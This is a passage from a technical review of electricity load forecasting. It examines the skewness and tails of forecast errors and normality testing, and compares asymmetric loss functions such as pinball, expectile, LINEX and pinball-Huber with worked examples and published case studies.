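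This evidence is weaker than it may seem because Yu and Tang fitted the model to those same two years. The errors are also those left after their model corrected PJM's forecast, and two years contain only 730 daily peaks. They held back 2024 as a test and report a mean absolute error of 2,814 MW for that year, or 1.84% of a 153 GW system load, but they do not report how the errors were distributed. Still, daily peaks are similar hours, and errors from similar hours may well be closer to Gaussian than errors from the whole day.

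The most recent figures from California are mostly averages. CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026), a July presentation, puts the mean absolute percentage error of day-ahead forecasts since 1 May near 2.3% across the areas in its extended day-ahead market. Such averages are a poor guide to the largest under-forecasts. Using California data from November 2023 to November 2025, Hong and Lee found that models with similar percentage errors could need materially different reserves to cover them.

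CAISO also tracks how often its upward and downward reserve requirements are enough, with a target of 90%. In May 2026, the downward requirement for its own area was enough 94% of the time, while the upward one performed as expected. In June, both exceeded the target. The requirements also allow for errors in wind and solar forecasts, so these results measure load errors only indirectly.

The same presentation describes a newer source of bias. When large consumers connect to the grid, a model trained on data from 2022 onwards can forecast too low, because load was lower in most of those years. If the new consumers add about the same load to every hour, the errors are biased but not skewed.

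### Skewed load and skewed errors

Load is usually skewed over a year, but the errors need not be skewed the same way, because a forecaster who expects a hot afternoon may predict its extreme load accurately. In Hodge and colleagues' data, California's load ranged from 8,296 MW below its average to 21,096 MW above, and New York's from 6,805 MW below to 14,788 MW above. Load in both places had its longer tail at the top, whereas the forecast errors had theirs at the bottom, where the forecasts were too high.

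For a given hour, temperature and recent load, the forecast is a single number. Subtracting it from the actual load doesn't change the skewness, so the error is exactly as skewed as the load is under those conditions. The skewness of a whole year's load is a weaker guide to the skewness of the errors, because it comes largely from seasons and times of day, which the forecast should already account for.

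Errors in load forecasts for single homes remain quite skewed. *Probabilistic load forecasting for the low voltage network* (Gilbert, Browell and Stephen, 2022) used half-hourly readings from 742 London smart meters, grouped into an invented network with 16 to 45 meters on each feeder. It modelled single homes with the generalised beta prime distribution, which allows only positive loads and can have a long upper tail. It modelled feeders and substations with a Gaussian whose spread changes with the time of day. The Gaussian was a modelling choice, so it doesn't prove that feeder errors are symmetric.

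Aggregation reduces skewness, and does so quickly if the errors of different homes are independent. The sum of n independent, identically distributed errors has 1/√n of the skewness and 1/n of the excess kurtosis of a single error. Suppose each home's errors have a skewness of 3 and an excess kurtosis of 20. These fall to 0.75 and 1.25 for 16 homes, 0.47 and 0.5 for 40 homes, and 0.13 and 0.04 for 500 homes. On a grid with millions of customers, both would be practically zero.

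Measured errors for whole grids don't behave like that, as New York's excess kurtosis shows. A wrong temperature forecast, for example, causes errors for most customers at once, and these don't average out. Household errors are skewed in the opposite direction from California's, so they can't explain its skewness of −0.44.

Forecast scores can be skewed even when the errors are symmetric. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that most Winkler scores were small and a minority very large. The Winkler score is the width of a forecast interval plus a penalty when the load falls outside it. Scores like this can't be negative, so they often have a long upper tail. For example, the squares of Gaussian errors have a skewness of about 2.8.

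### Pooled errors and errors at a given hour

Most published error distributions pool all the hours of a year. The pool can be skewed even if the errors in every hour are symmetric. For example, it is skewed to the right if half the hours are calm, with errors from N(0, 1), and half are volatile, with errors from N(1, 4), where the second number is the variance.

The pooled mean is 0.5. The pooled variance is the average variance, 2.5, plus the variance of the two means, 0.25, which makes 2.75. For a Gaussian group whose mean lies a distance d from the pooled mean, the average cubed deviation is d³ + 3dσ². This gives

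calm hours: (−0.5)³ + 3 × (−0.5) × 1 = −1.625

volatile hours: 0.5³ + 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 6.125.

The third moments of the two halves about the pooled mean average 2.25, so the skewness of the pool is 2.25 / 2.75^1.5 ≈ 0.49. Its excess kurtosis is about 0.88, although each half's is zero.

If the volatile hours have a mean of −1 instead, the skewness becomes −0.49. Two groups of hours with Gaussian errors can therefore produce values much like California's −0.44 and 0.92. We can't tell whether California's errors arose this way, because Hodge and colleagues published the average error by hour and month but not the spread or skewness.

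In general, the third central moment of pooled errors, which is the numerator of skewness, has three parts:

pooled third moment = average third moment within hours + third moment of the hourly means + 3 × covariance of the hourly means and variances.

Only the first part measures skewness at a given hour. In the example, the first and second parts are both zero, and the covariance of 0.75 accounts for the whole 2.25. Hours that are both harder to predict and under-forecast on average will therefore skew the pool positively. If the means are equal and only the variances differ, the pool is symmetric but still has heavy tails.

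A model trained on the example's data can identify the volatile hours, so it should forecast 1 unit higher in those hours and, if it gives a distribution, a larger spread. A Gaussian likelihood with a separate variance for each kind of hour would then be exactly right, while a skewed loss fitted to the pooled errors would be wrong for both kinds.

Reserve sized from the pooled errors is also too large for calm hours and too small for volatile ones. A reserve of 4.29 units above the original forecast covers 97.5% of the pooled errors. The error almost never exceeds this reserve in calm hours, but exceeds it 5% of the time in volatile hours, twice as often as the operator intended.

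One remedy is to estimate the error distribution separately for different conditions. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses past errors from hours that resemble the coming one, for instance in forecast level or how fast the forecast is changing. It estimates the distribution from those errors without assuming a shape, and combines the distributions for load, wind and solar. On synthetic data based on New York's grid, the method met its coverage targets with less reserve than fixed rules needed.

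### Checking for normality

A quantile-quantile (Q–Q) plot is a good first check of whether errors are Gaussian. It plots the i-th smallest of n errors against the Gaussian quantile for a probability of about (i − 0.5)/n. Gaussian errors lie close to a straight line. Heavy tails produce an S shape, with the points on the right above the line and those on the left below it. Positive skewness bends both ends up, and negative skewness bends them down. The plot for New York in Hodge and colleagues' paper has the S shape. It also shows how many megawatts separate each tail from the line.

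The Shapiro–Wilk test condenses much the same comparison into one number,

W = (Σ aᵢ e₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (eᵢ − ē)²,

where e₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest error, ē is the mean error and the weights aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted Gaussian sample. W is close to the squared correlation of the points in the Q–Q plot. It is near 1 for Gaussian errors, and a value too far below 1 leads to rejection. Hodge and colleagues rejected normality for all three of their data sets at a significance level of 0.000001.

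With 8,760 hourly errors, even a harmless departure from normality can produce a rejection at such a small significance level. The test also assumes that the errors are independent, which hourly errors are not. Möbius and colleagues found a strong linear relation between each German error and the one an hour earlier, and *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2022) notes a marked seasonal pattern in German load errors from 2016 to 2020. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.9 and fades geometrically as the hours get further apart, a year of hourly errors estimates the mean only as precisely as about 460 independent errors would.

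Correlation also makes estimates of skewness less certain. The standard error of the skewness is 0.026 for 8,760 independent Gaussian errors but about 0.066 with the same correlation of 0.9, and heavy tails would raise it further. California's day-ahead skewness of −0.44 is probably still real, at least for 2010, but its two-day-ahead skewness of −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero.

A more useful measure of the Gaussian's fit is its error at the quantile someone plans to use. The Cornish–Fisher expansion adjusts Gaussian quantiles for skewness and kurtosis. For California's day-ahead errors, it puts the under-forecast that only 0.5% of hours exceed at about 2,130 MW, against 2,280 MW for the Gaussian. For over-forecasts, it gives about 2,670 MW, against 2,110 MW. This approximation suggests that the Gaussian was good enough for upward reserve at this level but considerably understated surpluses.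 The largest errors of the year show that it failed further out in both tails.

### When normal residuals improve a forecast

In *On Normality Assumption in Residual Simulation for Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2017) asked whether assuming normal errors improves probabilistic forecasts, regardless of whether the errors pass a normality test. Xie's dissertation, *Probabilistic Electric Load Forecasting* (2016), gives detailed results for three linear models of a North Carolina electricity cooperative's load. The simplest model had no calendar variables, the second added month, weekday and hour, and the third also used recent temperatures.

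Xie first tested each year's model errors with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the errors and that of a fitted Gaussian. The errors pass at the 5% level if this gap is no more than about 0.886/√n, where n is the number of errors. The table averages the pass rates over the three models and the years 2005 to 2010.

| Grouping of the errors | Errors per group, roughly | Largest gap tolerated | Groups that passed |
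|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,760 | 0.0095 | 6% |
| Weekday | 1,250 | 0.025 | 2% |
| Month | 730 | 0.033 | 4% |
| Hour | 365 | 0.046 | 16% |
| Month and weekday | 100 | 0.09 | 32% |
| Weekday and hour | 50 | 0.12 | 63% |
| Month and hour | 30 | 0.16 | 75% |

Errors may be closer to normal once the month and hour are fixed, because grouping undoes some of the pooling. But a high pass rate is weak evidence that they are mostly normal, because the test allows a gap 17 times as large on 30 errors as on a full year. The pass rate also rises as the groups get smaller, whereas about 95% of the groups would pass at any size if the errors in every group were Gaussian and independent.

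Xie then added 100 random normal residuals to each hour's forecasts, which already covered a range of possible temperatures. The residuals' mean and standard deviation came from the previous year's errors, either pooled or grouped by calendar. The score was the pinball loss averaged over many quantiles, and a lower score is better.

For the simplest model, the best grouping cut the average score by 26%, from 129.2 to 96.0. The second model improved only from 94.4 to 93.5 and the third from 93.6 to 93.4, and some groupings made the third slightly worse. These are the best results in hindsight, so a forecaster choosing the grouping in advance could expect slightly smaller improvements. For the two better models, Xie saw no clear relation between how many groups passed the normality test and how good the forecasts were.

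The large gain for the simplest model probably has little to do with normality. That model ignores the time of day, so its errors contain a regular daily pattern. Simulating residuals separately for each month and hour gives each group its own mean, which restores much of that pattern. When the residuals were simulated without grouping, the score fell only to 123.1.

The contrast is weaker for neural networks, where a network with the third model's inputs still improved by 4%, from 100.2 to 96.2. Xie tested only normal residuals, comparing them with no residuals, and left other distributions to future work, so a skewed or heavy-tailed distribution might have done better.

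## Standard asymmetric losses and the forecasts they produce

Load forecasters who want to penalise errors on one side more than on the other mostly choose among four standard losses: the pinball loss, asymmetric squared error, the linear-exponential loss and the pinball-Huber loss. If under-forecasts are penalised more heavily, the best forecast usually lies above the mean, even when the errors are symmetric.

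*Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* (Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim, 2017) traces the idea of asymmetric loss to Clive Granger, who argued in 1969 that real forecasting tasks rarely have quadratic costs. The weights below mostly come from assumed costs or the modeller's judgement, not from the observed errors.

### Pinball loss and the cost-ratio quantile

Suppose that each megawatt of under-forecast costs a and each megawatt of over-forecast costs b. The loss is then

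L(e) = a·e if e > 0, and b·|e| if e ≤ 0.

The pinball loss, also known as linear-linear cost, multiplies the size of each under-forecast by a and the size of each over-forecast by b. Its gradient with respect to the forecast is therefore −a for every under-forecast and +b for every over-forecast, whatever the size of the error.

To find the best forecast, consider raising it by one megawatt. If the load turns out higher than the forecast, this saves a. If the load turns out lower, it adds b. Write F(ŷ) for the probability that the load is at or below the forecast. The expected change in cost is

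b·F(ŷ) − a·(1 − F(ŷ)).

Raising the forecast pays as long as this is negative. It reaches zero when

F(ŷ) = a / (a + b),

so the cheapest forecast is the a/(a + b) quantile of the load. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Dividing the loss by a + b gives the usual form, with weights τ = a/(a + b) and 1 − τ.

Hong and Lee use this quantile for California. They estimate the cost ratio from market prices and multiply it by a "reliability premium" that the operator chooses, because prices leave out part of the cost of a shortage. In some calendar years, prices alone implied a quantile below 0.5, a forecast below the median. Hong and Lee never let the target fall that low, so even their market-based ratio depends a good deal on judgement.

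### An example with costs of three to one

Suppose that the errors around the mean forecast are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 851 MW, as large as that of California's day-ahead errors in 2010, and that a shortfall costs $30 per MWh and a surplus $10. The forecast with the lowest expected cost is then the 0.75 quantile, which lies 0.674 standard deviations, or 574 MW, above the mean.

Biswas and El Karoui (2026), in *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, derive a formula for the expected pinball loss. For Gaussian errors and a forecast z standard deviations above the mean, it gives

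expected cost = (a + b)·σ·[φ(z) + z(Φ(z) − τ)],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Forecasting the mean costs $13,580 per hour on average, and forecasting 574 MW higher costs $10,817, or 20% less. The average shortfall drops from 340 to 127 MW, while the average surplus rises from 340 to 701 MW.

The forecast's RMSE rises by 21%, from 851 to 1,026 MW, so it is worse by the usual measure. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar reversal for solar power. When promising too much energy was penalized three times as heavily as promising too little, one model had a lower cost than a combination of models, even though the combination had a lower RMSE.

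The second term in the formula is zero at the best forecast, so the saving relative to the mean forecast is 1 − exp(−z²/2). This saving depends on the cost ratio but not on the spread.

| Cost of shortfall to surplus | Best quantile | Shift above the mean (MW) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | 216 | 3% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 367 | 9% |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 574 | 20% |
| 5 to 1 | 0.83 | 823 | 37% |
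| 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 1,136 | 59% |

For mild asymmetries the saving is small. Dress and colleagues found a similarly small saving when forecasting the resale prices of leased cars, where allowing for a two-to-one cost ratio saved about 8% compared with the best standard model.

The shift in megawatts grows in proportion to the spread of the errors. With the same three-to-one costs, it is 270 MW on a quiet night when the standard deviation is 400 MW, and 809 MW on a hot afternoon when the standard deviation is 1,200 MW. A flexible model trained on pinball loss can learn this difference from its inputs. Someone who knows the error distribution could also add the shift to a finished forecast, as *Minimizing the expected value of the asymmetric loss* (2019) does.

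### Asymmetric squared error and expectiles

Asymmetric squared error is a·e² for under-forecasts and b·e² for over-forecasts. Its gradient is −2a·e on the first side and 2b·|e| on the second, so it grows with the error. Setting the expected gradient to zero gives

a × average shortfall = b × average surplus,

where both averages run over all hours and count hours on the other side as zero. The forecast that satisfies this is the τ-expectile, again with τ = a/(a + b). The 0.5 expectile is the mean.

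A quantile depends only on how often the load falls on each side of the forecast, while an expectile also depends on how far away it falls. The five equally likely loads from 90 to 160 MW have a mean of 110 MW, a 0.75 quantile of 105 MW and a 0.75 expectile of 124.3 MW. Asymmetric squared error with a larger weight on under-forecasts always moves the forecast above the mean.

In the Gaussian example, weighting squared errors three to one shifts the forecast by 371 MW instead of 574 MW. If costs are actually linear, this forecast still saves 18%, compared with 20% for the best forecast. Choosing the wrong shape for the loss function therefore does little harm here, provided the errors are close to Gaussian.

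### Linear-exponential loss

The linear-exponential loss, often shortened to LINEX, is

L(e) = exp(c·e) − c·e − 1.

With a positive rate c, the penalty grows exponentially for large under-forecasts and almost linearly for large over-forecasts. The gradient with respect to the forecast is c(1 − exp(c·e)). Setting its expected value to zero gives E[exp(c(Y − ŷ))] = 1, and therefore

ŷ = (1/c)·log E[exp(c·Y)].

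If Y is Gaussian with mean m and variance σ², then E[exp(c·Y)] = exp(c·m + c²σ²/2). The best forecast is

ŷ = m + c·σ²/2.

The shift grows with the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples it.

A rate of about 0.00159 per MW gives the same 574 MW shift as before. The penalty for an under-forecast is then 1.1 times that for an equal over-forecast at 100 MW, 2.9 times at 1,000 MW and 29 times at 3,000 MW. This growing asymmetry might suit an operator who can absorb small errors either way but fears a large shortfall. It also makes training very sensitive to single hours. California's largest two-day-ahead under-forecast was 4,972 MW, and its gradient would outweigh the combined gradients of at least 2,600 over-forecast hours.

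### Pinball-Huber loss

The pinball loss has a corner at zero, where its gradient jumps from one value to another. The pinball-Huber loss rounds off the corner by giving different weights to the two sides of a Huber loss with threshold δ:

- τ·e²/2 for under-forecasts up to δ, and τ·(δ|e| − δ²/2) for larger ones;
- (1 − τ)·e²/2 for over-forecasts up to δ, and (1 − τ)·(δ|e| − δ²/2) for larger ones.

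The gradient with respect to the forecast is −τ·e for under-forecasts up to the threshold δ and −τ·δ for larger ones. For over-forecasts, it is (1 − τ)·|e| up to the threshold and (1 − τ)·δ beyond it.

In *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, Taggart (2021) calls the resulting forecast a Huber quantile. It approaches the τ-quantile as δ shrinks to zero and the τ-expectile as δ grows. It depends only on the distribution within δ of the forecast, which helps when the far tails are hard to estimate. *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (2023) trains neural networks to forecast Huber quantiles.

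Modellers can set δ from stated preferences. According to Taggart, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose a threshold of 3 °C for scoring maximum temperature forecasts with the symmetric Huber loss. Its staff believed the public would mind one 4 °C miss more than five 1 °C misses, but would find a 9 °C miss not much worse than an 8 °C one.

The table shows how far each of the four losses shifts the forecast above the mean, in megawatts. Three of them use three-to-one weights. The pinball-Huber threshold is 500 MW, and the linear-exponential loss uses the rate given above.

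| Loss | Gaussian errors, σ = 851 | Gaussian errors, σ = 1,702 | Laplace errors, σ = 851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 574 | 1,148 | 417 |
| Asymmetric squared | 371 | 743 | 341 |
| Pinball-Huber | 474 | 1,036 | 351 |
| Linear-exponential | 574 | 2,296 | 1,518 |

More of the Laplace errors are small, so the 0.75 quantile moves closer to the mean. The linear-exponential forecast moves much further from it, because it depends on the extreme tail. At rates above 0.00166 per MW, the expected linear-exponential loss under these errors would be infinite. Since real load errors have heavy tails, the formula m + c·σ²/2 can badly understate how far this loss raises the forecast.

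### Support vector regression in New South Wales

In *Support vector regression with asymmetric loss for optimal electric load forecasting*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested support vector regression with a pinball loss on half-hourly load from New South Wales, Australia. Support vector regression keeps a model's weights small and ignores errors within a narrow margin. They trained on 28 days from February 2019, tested on the next 19 days, and forecast one, three and five half-hours ahead. The inputs were the previous day's loads and the time of day, but not temperature.

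They treated the whole state as one retailer. A surplus cost A$80 per MWh, close to the average wholesale price, as if the retailer had to throw unused power away. A shortfall cost A$600 per MWh in one scenario and A$900 in the other, which gives target quantiles of 0.88 and 0.92. The table shows mean daily costs in thousands of Australian dollars.

| Shortfall cost per MWh | Half-hours ahead | Ordinary support vector regression | Quantile regression | Asymmetric support vector regression | Saving over ordinary version |
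|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$600 | 1 | 491 | 271 | 268 | 45% |
| A$600 | 3 | 1,235 | 687 | 683 | 45% |
| A$600 | 5 | 1,809 | 1,047 | 1,046 | 42% |
| A$900 | 1 | 699 | 300 | 298 | 57% |
| A$900 | 3 | 1,773 | 769 | 766 | 57% |
| A$900 | 5 | 2,596 | 1,187 | 1,185 | 54% |

The dollar amounts are probably double what they should be, because the cost formula counts a one-megawatt error lasting half an hour as a full megawatt-hour. This doesn't affect the percentages.

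Linear quantile regression, which minimises plain pinball loss, achieved about 99% or more of the saving in every case. This is unsurprising, because cross-validation set the margin within which errors are ignored to almost zero, making the loss very close to plain pinball loss.

Much of the saving also follows from the assumed prices. These cost ratios imply savings of 51% and 62% for Gaussian errors, and 42% and 54% for Laplace errors. The measured savings fall roughly between the two, so the experiment mainly confirms that the models forecast their target quantiles accurately on new data. Their forecasts were too high in 89% to 93% of half-hours, close to the targets. A retailer that could resell its surplus would face a different cost ratio and want a different quantile.

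### Recurrent networks in France, Germany and Hungary

Ghanim, Issa and Awad (2023), in *An Asymmetric Loss with Anomaly Detection LSTM Framework for Power Consumption Prediction*, trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent neural network, to forecast load one hour ahead. They trained on hourly data from 2015 to 2018, tested on 2019 data, and compared two asymmetric losses with MSE. Both losses weighted under-forecasts by 5 and over-forecasts by 2. The researchers chose these weights by tuning rather than deriving them from costs.

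The first loss, AL1, is linear for under-forecasts smaller than 1 on the scaled data and quadratic for larger ones. For over-forecasts, it is quadratic below 1 and linear above. The second, AL2, is linear for all under-forecasts. For over-forecasts, it is zero below 0.005, quadratic from there to 0.01, and linear above 0.01.

The table gives the RMSE of under- and over-forecasts separately, in scaled units and averaged over three seasonal models. The German and Hungarian figures are for data from which the researchers had removed outliers, including the 1% they added themselves.

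| Country | Under-forecasts: MSE | AL1 | AL2 | Over-forecasts: MSE | AL1 | AL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.054 | 0.152 | 0.094 |
| Germany | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.141 | 0.079 |
| Hungary | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.136 | 0.099 |

In France, AL1 almost eliminated large under-forecasts but nearly tripled the over-forecast error. In Germany, it reduced under-forecast error by only 9% and more than doubled over-forecast error. In Hungary, it did worse than MSE on both under-forecast and over-forecast error, so no cost ratio could justify it on these two measures.

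The gradient of AL1 probably explains much of the forecast inflation. It has size 5 for any small under-forecast but 4E for an over-forecast of size E, so it approaches zero as the over-forecast shrinks. At E = 0.05, a typical error here, the effective ratio is 25 to 1, ten times the nominal 5 to 2. The penalty on over-forecasts therefore does little to stop training from raising the forecast until the surplus is quite large. AL2's flat and quadratic parts cover only tiny errors, so it behaves almost like an ordinary 5-to-2 pinball loss, and its forecasts rose less.

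Ghanim and colleagues did not calculate the cost of either kind of error, so it is unclear whether the French result is an improvement or a waste of generating capacity.

### Pinball-Huber in Taixing

In *Pinball-Huber boosted extreme learning machine regression*, Yang, Lou and colleagues (2024) wanted more accurate forecasts from data with outliers and uneven noise, and did not consider the costs of errors. They used 1,175 load readings, roughly one a day, from the Chinese city of Taixing between May 2018 and August 2021. They trained on the first 940 readings and tested on the rest.

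The model was an extreme learning machine, a network with one hidden layer and fixed random input weights, so training fits only the output weights. For one-step-ahead forecasts, its RMSE was 96.9 with pinball-Huber loss, 157.7 with squared error and 330.4 with the ordinary Huber loss.

The two Huber losses are nearly the same curve apart from their overall scale. The pinball-Huber loss had τ = 0.45 and δ = 1.25, while the ordinary one weighted positive and negative errors equally and had a default δ of 1.345. The shape of the loss can therefore hardly explain a 71% lower RMSE, which more likely comes from the random weights, or from how the scale interacts with the penalty on large output weights.

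Pinball-Huber's advantage over squared error was also less consistent at longer horizons. Three steps ahead, its RMSE was 167.3 against 183.4, but seven steps ahead it was slightly worse, at 222.3 against 216.9. Its published five-step accuracy figures are identical to those for absolute error, perhaps because of a copying mistake.

Yang and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to tune the network for each loss. This reduced the one-step RMSE to 84.3 for pinball-Huber, 86.6 for a smooth symmetric loss called log-cosh and 96.1 for squared error. Over the four horizons, the tuned pinball-Huber model beat squared error by 5% to 12%. This gain is more believable, though it comes from only 235 test readings.

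Cross-validation gave τ values between 0.30 and 0.50. Values below 0.5 penalise over-forecasts more than under-forecasts, which lowers the forecast. Someone worried about shortages would want τ above 0.5, so a τ chosen for accuracy cannot replace one based on costs.

### Weighting by demand level at Oslo Airport

In *Enhancing peak electricity demand forecasting for commercial buildings*, Nygård, Grøtan and colleagues (2025) gave squared errors more weight when demand was high. They trained an LSTM on two years of hourly data from Oslo Airport, including temperature and passenger numbers. Their best model had a MAPE of 5.54% (±1.00 percentage points).

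Such a loss treats a peak hour as more important than a quiet one, but for a given actual load it penalises errors in both directions equally. The best forecast under a weight w(Y) is

ŷ = E[w(Y)·Y] / E[w(Y)].

If the weight on each squared error depends only on information available beforehand, such as the hour, it cancels out and the optimal forecast is still the mean. If the weight rises with the actual load, the optimal forecast is above the mean. With weights proportional to load, it equals the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. For California in 2010 that would add only 28 MW, so weighting by load is a poor substitute for a loss that reflects unequal costs.

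In his master's thesis on the same airport, *Predicting electricity demand*, Grøtan compared the weighted loss with MSE and two other losses and concluded that the weighted loss made peak forecasts significantly more reliable. The lowest MAPE in the thesis was 4.53%, but MAPE is a poor measure of peak accuracy. *A New Loss Function for Enhancing Peak Prediction in Time Series Data* (2025) proposes another such loss for highly variable series.

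### Inflated forecasts

Too large a weight can lead to higher costs than no weight at all. In the Gaussian example, if a forecaster trains with three-to-one weights but shortfalls and surpluses actually cost the same, the additional 574 MW raises the expected cost by 22%. The shift lowers the expected cost only if the true ratio is above about 1.7 to 1.

In *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting*, Zuo, Qin and Wang (2025) built an assistant that lets grid operators customise the loss in ordinary language, including separate penalties for over-forecasting and under-forecasting. Their experiments minimised mean absolute error, which penalises both equally, so they did not test whether operators would choose good penalties.

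Inflated forecasts can improve measures of shortage risk. Hong and Lee took models trained on MSE and trained them further on pinball losses for the 0.025, 0.5 and 0.975 quantiles. For one model, iTransformer, the reserve needed to cover 99.5% of cases fell from 28.7% to 13.8% of the forecast. But its average over-forecast rose from 109 to 1,862 MW, and its MAPE rose from 9.3% to 10.1%. Much of the capacity had moved from the reserve into the schedule, which Hong and Lee call "fake safety".

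The two outer quantiles had equal weights, so the loss did not favor over-forecasting. The inflation must have had another cause, perhaps the additional training or a difference between the training and test periods. Hong and Lee then added a penalty for over-forecasting on average. It reduced iTransformer's over-forecast to 456 MW and its MAPE to 5.0%, but the over-forecast of another model, PowerMamba, rose from 480 to 2,027 MW. A forecaster therefore has to check the average error on new data, even when the loss includes a term meant to control it.

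### The same tilt at every hour

A pinball loss with fixed weights can shift the forecast further when errors are more spread out, but it always targets the same quantile. The best quantile may change with the time of day, because a shortfall probably costs less at 3 a.m., when plenty of units have room to increase output, than in the evening. For example, a shortfall might cost three times as much as an equal surplus in the evening and the same as a surplus at night. With normally distributed errors, three-to-one weights would then cut the expected cost by 20% in the evening but raise it by 22% at night, compared with an unshifted forecast.

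*A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems* (2012) notes that even an asymmetric cost rarely stays constant. *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* by Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021) gives an example from simulated power-system costs. For errors of one sign, a single loss function fitted to the whole day overstated the cost at hour 8 and understated it at hour 19. Separate loss functions for each hour matched the costs more closely but required more computation.

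## Fitting a loss to the observed distribution of errors

A modeller can also derive a loss from a model's past errors by fitting a probability density to them and retraining the model with the negative logarithm of that density as the loss. If the density is correct and has a mean of zero, the new loss still targets the mean load, even if the loss is asymmetric. It can make the estimates more precise, but it adds no safety margin against shortages. If the density is wrong, the new loss can bias the forecasts, whereas squared error still targets the mean.

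### Error-fitted losses in load forecasting

Load forecasters have often fitted distributions to their errors but have seldom used the fitted distribution as the loss for training a model. Nowicka-Zagrajek and Weron came close to doing so in *Modeling electricity loads in California*. They took daily loads for 1999 and 2000, removed the weekly and annual cycles, and fitted a time-series model to the day-to-day changes. The errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a hyperbolic distribution fitted them better. Its log-density is a hyperbola with nearly straight tails, while a Gaussian's is a parabola.

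The Kolmogorov statistic, which grows with the largest gap between the observed and fitted distributions, was 1.57 for the hyperbolic distribution and 1.80 for the Gaussian. The usual critical values are 1.63 at the 1% level and 1.36 at the 5% level, so the hyperbolic distribution passes at the 1% level but fails at the 5% level. Nowicka-Zagrajek and Weron did not re-estimate their model with the new distribution, and they left its value for forecasting to later work.

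Other researchers keep the point forecast unchanged and add a distribution around it afterwards. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) starts from a Gaussian model of the mean load, then fits quantile regressions to the errors because the assumption of a fixed variance fails in practice. *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions* (2026) uses a neural network to fit skewed error distributions around existing predictions, with parameters that vary with the inputs. The "residual-informed" loss in *RI-Loss* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to squared error that rewards dependence between the errors and random noise, but despite its name it is not fitted to the observed distribution of errors.

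### The procedure

Feng and colleagues work out the theory for linear models. They fit a first regression, estimate a smooth density from its errors, and use that density to build the loss for a final regression. Each step uses a different part of the data. The procedure doesn't need to be repeated if the first regression is reasonably accurate.

1. Train a first model on squared error and collect its errors on later periods that it did not see in training. A flexible network's errors on its own training data are usually too small.
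2. Check the largest errors for faulty data, and look for biases that depend on the hour or month. A better model should remove these biases, so they don't belong in the density.
3. Fit several densities by maximum likelihood, and keep the one that gives the highest likelihood to errors left out of the fit.
4. Take the negative logarithm and drop any terms that stay constant during training.
5. Re-centre the density so that its mean is zero.
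6. Check that the loss is convex and that its gradient neither explodes nor vanishes for large errors.
7. Retrain the model, and compare it with the first one on a period that neither has seen.

Step 5 matters because the first model may be biased. Feng and colleagues prove that shifting the loss horizontally changes only the intercept of a linear model whose errors do not depend on its inputs. Adding a constant to such a model's forecasts therefore has the same effect.

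In step 6, a convex loss guarantees that training a linear model can't get stuck in a false minimum. Very heavy-tailed densities, such as Student's *t*, give losses that are not convex. Feng and colleagues replace such a loss with the convex loss that gives the most precise coefficients. They also show that the obvious alternative, using maximum likelihood to choose among the densities that give convex losses, can produce far less precise coefficients.

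### A loss from California's errors

The hyperbolic density has a location μ, a width δ and two shape parameters, α and β. By the rule from Grillo and colleagues that links losses to densities, its loss is

L(e) = α√(δ² + (e − μ)²) − β(e − μ).

Hodge and colleagues published hyperbolic fits for their 2010 errors but used them only to describe the distribution. They report π and ζ instead of α and β, which can be calculated as β = πζ/δ and α = ζ√(1 + π²)/δ. For California's day-ahead errors, with the sign reversed, the parameters are α = 0.00276 and β = −0.00073 per MW, δ = 1,156 MW and μ = 565 MW.

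Far from its minimum, the loss is almost a straight line on each side. Its slope approaches α − β = 0.00349 per MW for under-forecasts and α + β = 0.00203 for over-forecasts, a ratio of 1.72. The loss therefore resembles a pinball loss with its corner smoothed over roughly a thousand megawatts. It is convex, and its gradient never exceeds the outer slopes, so a single extreme hour cannot dominate training.

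The table gives the corresponding figures for all three published fits.

| Forecast | Width δ (MW) | Outer slope for under-forecasts, relative to over-forecasts | Error with the lowest loss (MW) | Mean of the fitted density (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, day ahead | 1,156 | 1.72 | +248 | +84 |
| California, two days ahead | 873 | 1.18 | +246 | +182 |
| New York, day ahead | 10 | 1.00 | +447 | +447 |

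The New York loss is almost exactly absolute error, shifted by 447 MW. It has almost no asymmetry, although the errors had a skewness of −0.38. A few extreme hours can produce that much skewness without changing the fitted density much. For California, most of the asymmetry disappears two days ahead, as the skewness did.

A model retrained with a loss fitted to California's day-ahead errors would reproduce the first model's error distribution, including its bias. The fitted density has a mean of about 84 MW, close to the 85 MW that Hodge and colleagues measured. Re-centring the density so that its mean is zero removes this bias.

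The correctly centred loss has its minimum at an error of +164 MW, as in this table of penalties. This is the mode of the density, its most likely error, and it lies 164 MW above the mean. Moving the minimum to zero would give a perfect forecast the smallest penalty, but the model would then forecast the mode of the load. Its forecasts would be 164 MW too high on average, which would add 3.7% to its mean squared error.

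| Size of error (MW) | Penalty for under-forecast | Penalty for over-forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 3.30 | 2.67 | 1.24 |
| 3,000 | 6.41 | 4.50 | 1.42 |
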